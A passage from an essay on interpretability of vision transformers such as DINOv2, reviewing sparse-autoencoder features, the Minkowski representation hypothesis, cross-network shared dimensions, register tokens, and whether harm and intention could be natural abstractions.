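The depth readout used concepts for converging lines, shadows and changes in texture. These resemble cues that people use, which is encouraging for researchers looking for recognisable variables. But all three readouts were trained on labelled or measured data, so their weights show which concepts are useful for a task, not which ones DINOv2's layers depend on. Masking the rabbit tests what activates an Elsewhere concept, but not how the concept affects later computation.

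### Are features directions at all?

SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each concept as a direction, with nearly perpendicular directions for different concepts. Fel and colleagues found several departures from this hypothesis. Some directions in the SAE's dictionary were more closely aligned than expected, and others came in opposite pairs that acted as two ends of one scale. A few position features were active almost everywhere. Within an image, the patch vectors formed smooth paths between a few extreme points, even after the researchers removed the position information. About ten such points per image reconstructed the vectors at least as well as the SAE did.

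"Into the Rabbit Hull" proposes the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which a concept is a landmark or a region rather than a direction. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so its output lies inside the shape that has those vectors as its corners. The layer adds up its heads' outputs, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of their shapes, which is the set of all points you can get by adding one point from each shape. For example, the representation of an image patch showing a rabbit might be the sum of a point from an "animal" shape, one from a "position" shape and one from a "depth" shape.

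If this is right, a researcher who strengthens "rabbit" by pushing a vector further and further in one direction will eventually get vectors that the network doesn't normally produce. It would be better to move the vector to the rabbit landmark and stop there.

A more serious difficulty is that different parts can have the same sum. A regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions, and also of three line segments. Someone who saw only the hexagon couldn't tell whether a network was combining two variables with three landmarks each or three variables with two landmarks each. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, concepts are discrete, but a network could have discrete concepts that can't be identified from its final vectors. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and the outputs of individual heads to narrow down the possibilities.

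The paper presents all this as a working hypothesis with preliminary evidence. The argument from attention applies to every transformer, so it doesn't by itself show that the landmarks correspond to anything a person would recognise.

Meeting the linear hypothesis's mathematical conditions wouldn't guarantee recognisable features either. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) gave a language model captions of image patches, along with how strongly a feature responded to each patch, and asked it to describe the feature. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's responses to other patches. The researchers used the correlation between predicted and real responses as an interpretability score, which they also checked in a user study. The usual measures of SAE quality, such as sparsity and reconstruction accuracy,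 didn't correlate with this score or with one another.

### How many features recur in other networks

Thasarathan and colleagues looked for shared features by training one SAE on three networks: DINOv2, a supervised ViT, and SigLIP (an image-text network similar to CLIP). At each training step, they picked one network at random, converted its vectors into feature values, and used those values to reconstruct the vectors of all three. This rewards features that carry information about every network.

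The first row below gives the share of a feature's activations in one network that coincide with activations in both other networks. The second row compares the shared dictionary with an SAE trained on each network alone, and counts two directions as a match if their cosine similarity is above 0.5.

| | DINOv2 | SigLIP | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations shared by all three (%) | 27 | 34 | 33 |
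| Shared features matched in the network's own SAE (%) | 26 | 23 | 38 |

The share of joint activations was 50 to 80 percent for roughly the first 100 features in the importance ranking. DINOv2 had features that the other two lacked, including some for converging perspective lines and tilted views.

The matches in the second row might involve different features in each network. At most 23 percent of the shared features can have a match in all three separate SAEs, and the true figure could be much lower. Features that often fired in all three networks at once were more likely to have matches, which suggests some overlap.

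A missing match doesn't prove that a network lacks the feature, because SAEs can differ even when trained on the same network. Thasarathan and colleagues used random vectors as a baseline, and none passed the 0.5 threshold. A second SAE trained on the same network would be a more informative baseline. For example, if two SAEs trained on DINOv2 had only 40 percent of their features in common, a match of 26 percent would be fairly good.

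They also report that features which fire together more often are more important for reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63. Firing frequency accounts for part of this correlation. A feature that fires more often has more chances to coincide with firing in the other networks, and it also tends to have a higher average activation, which is part of the importance score.

*SPARC* forces the networks to use the same features. It adds up the networks' scores for each feature and keeps the features with the highest totals, so a feature that scores 9 in one network and 1 in another ranks above one that scores 4 in both. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report a concept overlap of 0.80 between networks, compared with 0.22 for the universal SAE on the same test. The higher overlap comes largely from the method and isn't evidence that the networks independently developed the same features, though a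 common dictionary could be very useful for translating between them.

### Matching dimensions found separately

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, avoided this problem by analysing 162 networks separately before comparing them. For each network, they built a table S of the similarities between 22,248 photographs of objects and approximated it as

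S ≈ WWᵀ, with no negative entries in W

Each of W's 50 columns is a dimension that gives every photograph a weight. One column might give high weights to animals and another to red things. The researchers then paired up dimensions between every two networks and averaged how well each dimension matched its partners, correcting for chance. A score of 1 would mean that a dimension appeared in every network.

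The highest score was 0.54, about 64 percent of what repeated runs on the same network achieved. People who looked at the photographs with the highest weights for each dimension found no clear interpretation for 78 percent of the least shared dimensions, but for only 4 percent of the most shared ones. They judged 80 percent of the most shared dimensions to be about meaning, alone or together with appearance. This is some of the best evidence for the interpretability hope, because people can recognise most of the dimensions that recur across networks.

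However, the shared dimensions contributed no more than the others to the similarities between photographs in a network. A researcher who understood every shared dimension would still miss much of what makes two photographs similar in that network. Mahner and colleagues describe the convergence as "far from complete".

They also conclude that no single design choice explains which networks share more dimensions. But among networks with the same architecture and training images, the training task made a clear difference. Those trained to classify objects shared the most dimensions, and those trained to remove noise from images shared the fewest. Many of the 162 networks learned from human labels or captions, which could help explain why their shared dimensions make sense to people.

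*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions and found that most were specific to one network. A small group could be predicted from other networks, and those dimensions were also the easiest to predict from human brain scans. Untrained networks shared some dimensions too, though these matched the brain much less well. So a feature can recur just because similar architectures process the same images, without any network having learned it.

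Both studies compare whole photographs, and Chen and Bonner also removed information about location, so neither tests whether networks agree on which patches belong to the same animal.

### The same choices for different reasons

Two systems can also make similar judgements using different variables. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared people with VGG-16, an older supervised convolutional network, on picking the odd one out of three objects. They had 4.7 million human choices covering 1,854 objects. For VGG-16, they found the two pictures with the most similar vectors and counted the third as the network's choice.

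Given a guitar, an elephant and a chair, a person might pick the elephant as the odd one out because it is alive. A network might pick it because it is grey and the other two are brown. To look for such differences, the researchers found 68 dimensions that predicted people's choices and 70 that predicted those of a network, VGG-16. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as whether something is related to animals. More of the network's dimensions were about appearance, such as roundness, or mixed appearance with meaning. Four other networks had a similar visual bias.

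This is compatible with the finding that shared dimensions tend to be about meaning, because a network can share a few semantic dimensions with other networks and have many visual ones of its own.

A direct comparison with the matching human dimension showed that VGG-16's animal dimension left out many animals and included many things that weren't animals. Several standard techniques still supported the labels that people had given to the network's dimensions. The researchers used them to map which image regions drove a dimension, generate pictures that activated it strongly, and test the effect of changing properties such as colour and background. In the Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way humans do?*, Mahner says that these techniques would not have revealed the mismatch.

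Even if the ten pictures that activate a feature most all show animals, the label "animal" may be wrong for pictures further down the list. A monitor built on that label could then fail on pictures nobody checked.

### Patches used as storage

Some structure in ViTs has no obvious counterpart in human vision. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues found that large ViTs, including DINOv2, produce a few patch tokens with unusually long vectors, mostly in plain parts of the background. These tokens carry little information about their own patch but a lot about the whole image. When the researchers added a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch, the long vectors disappeared from the patch tokens. The networks had apparently been using background patches to store information about the whole image.

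The DINOv2 model that Fel and colleagues studied has four registers. In a blog post about that work, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report hundreds of concepts that fire only on registers and one that fires only on the class token. The register concepts encode things like lighting, motion blur and artistic style.

People easily recognise blur or a painting style, so only the way the network stores these properties is unfamiliar. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about which concepts a learner has, not where it stores them, so registers aren't evidence against it. But they make those concepts harder to find. In a network without registers, a feature for motion blur might fire on one patch of sky, and a researcher who assumed that each token describes its own patch would misinterpret the feature.

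### From objects to harm and intention

Alignment researchers would usually rather find a network's variable for harm or intention than its variable for dogs. The redundancy argument for natural latents also gives a reason to expect such variables. Someone who wants tea fills a kettle, takes out a cup and looks for the milk. Each action is evidence of the intention, and once an observer knows the intention, the actions are less informative about one another. Intention is therefore a plausible natural latent over a person's actions, much as velocity is over the patches of a rigid object. Any learner that predicts what people do next would benefit from tracking intention.

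There is some evidence that networks can represent categories that go beyond a single shape or texture. The most widely shared dimensions in the 162 networks were about meaning. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also scored how well SAE features in DINOv2 captured broad categories such as "vehicle", which contain narrower ones such as "car". Of 491,520 SAE features, 479 scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors and none of DINOv2's 61,440 original features. That is only about one SAE feature in a thousand, but a network may not need many features for broad categories.

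These categories are still made up of visible things. Objects have borders, and their parts move together, which gives very different learners the same clues. Harm offers no such clues, since a broken arm, an insult and a stolen pension have no outline, texture or movement in common. Networks already have trouble with easier cases. Google DeepMind (2025) notes that a system that can identify hundreds of car models might still miss what a car and an aeroplane have in common, such as being large metal vehicles.

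Harm also depends on purposes and values. A surgeon and an attacker may both cut someone, and whether the cut counts as harm depends on consent, what would have happened otherwise, and whose interests matter. Two learners could predict every physical consequence of the cut equally well and still classify it differently. A learner that draws a dog's border in the wrong place will make worse predictions about what moves together, but one that misclassifies harm may predict just as well as one that doesn't.

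Networks trained to predict human writing are penalized if they don't learn what people call harmful, so they could well converge on a concept of harm. But they would have learned it from a common human source, just as image networks may have learned their objects from photographs that people framed. Agreement among the text-trained networks would be evidence about how people use the word "harm", and people disagree about many of the difficult cases.

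Intention is a better candidate for a natural abstraction than harm because it helps to predict behaviour even when nobody describes it. But the redundancy argument, that an observer can recover an intention from almost any part of the behaviour, is weakest when someone is hiding their intentions. A swindler makes most visible actions suggest an honest purpose. The real intention may show in only a few actions, and a learner that relied on the redundant clues would get it wrong. Alignment researchers often most need to know the intention in cases like this.

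A first test could use pairs of short films in which the same movement serves different purposes, such as pushing someone to hurt them or to get them out of the way of a car. Researchers would look for an intention feature in one network, use unrelated films to find its counterpart in a second network, and then test both features on the pairs. If the features tracked only the push, they would respond the same way to the attack and the rescue.
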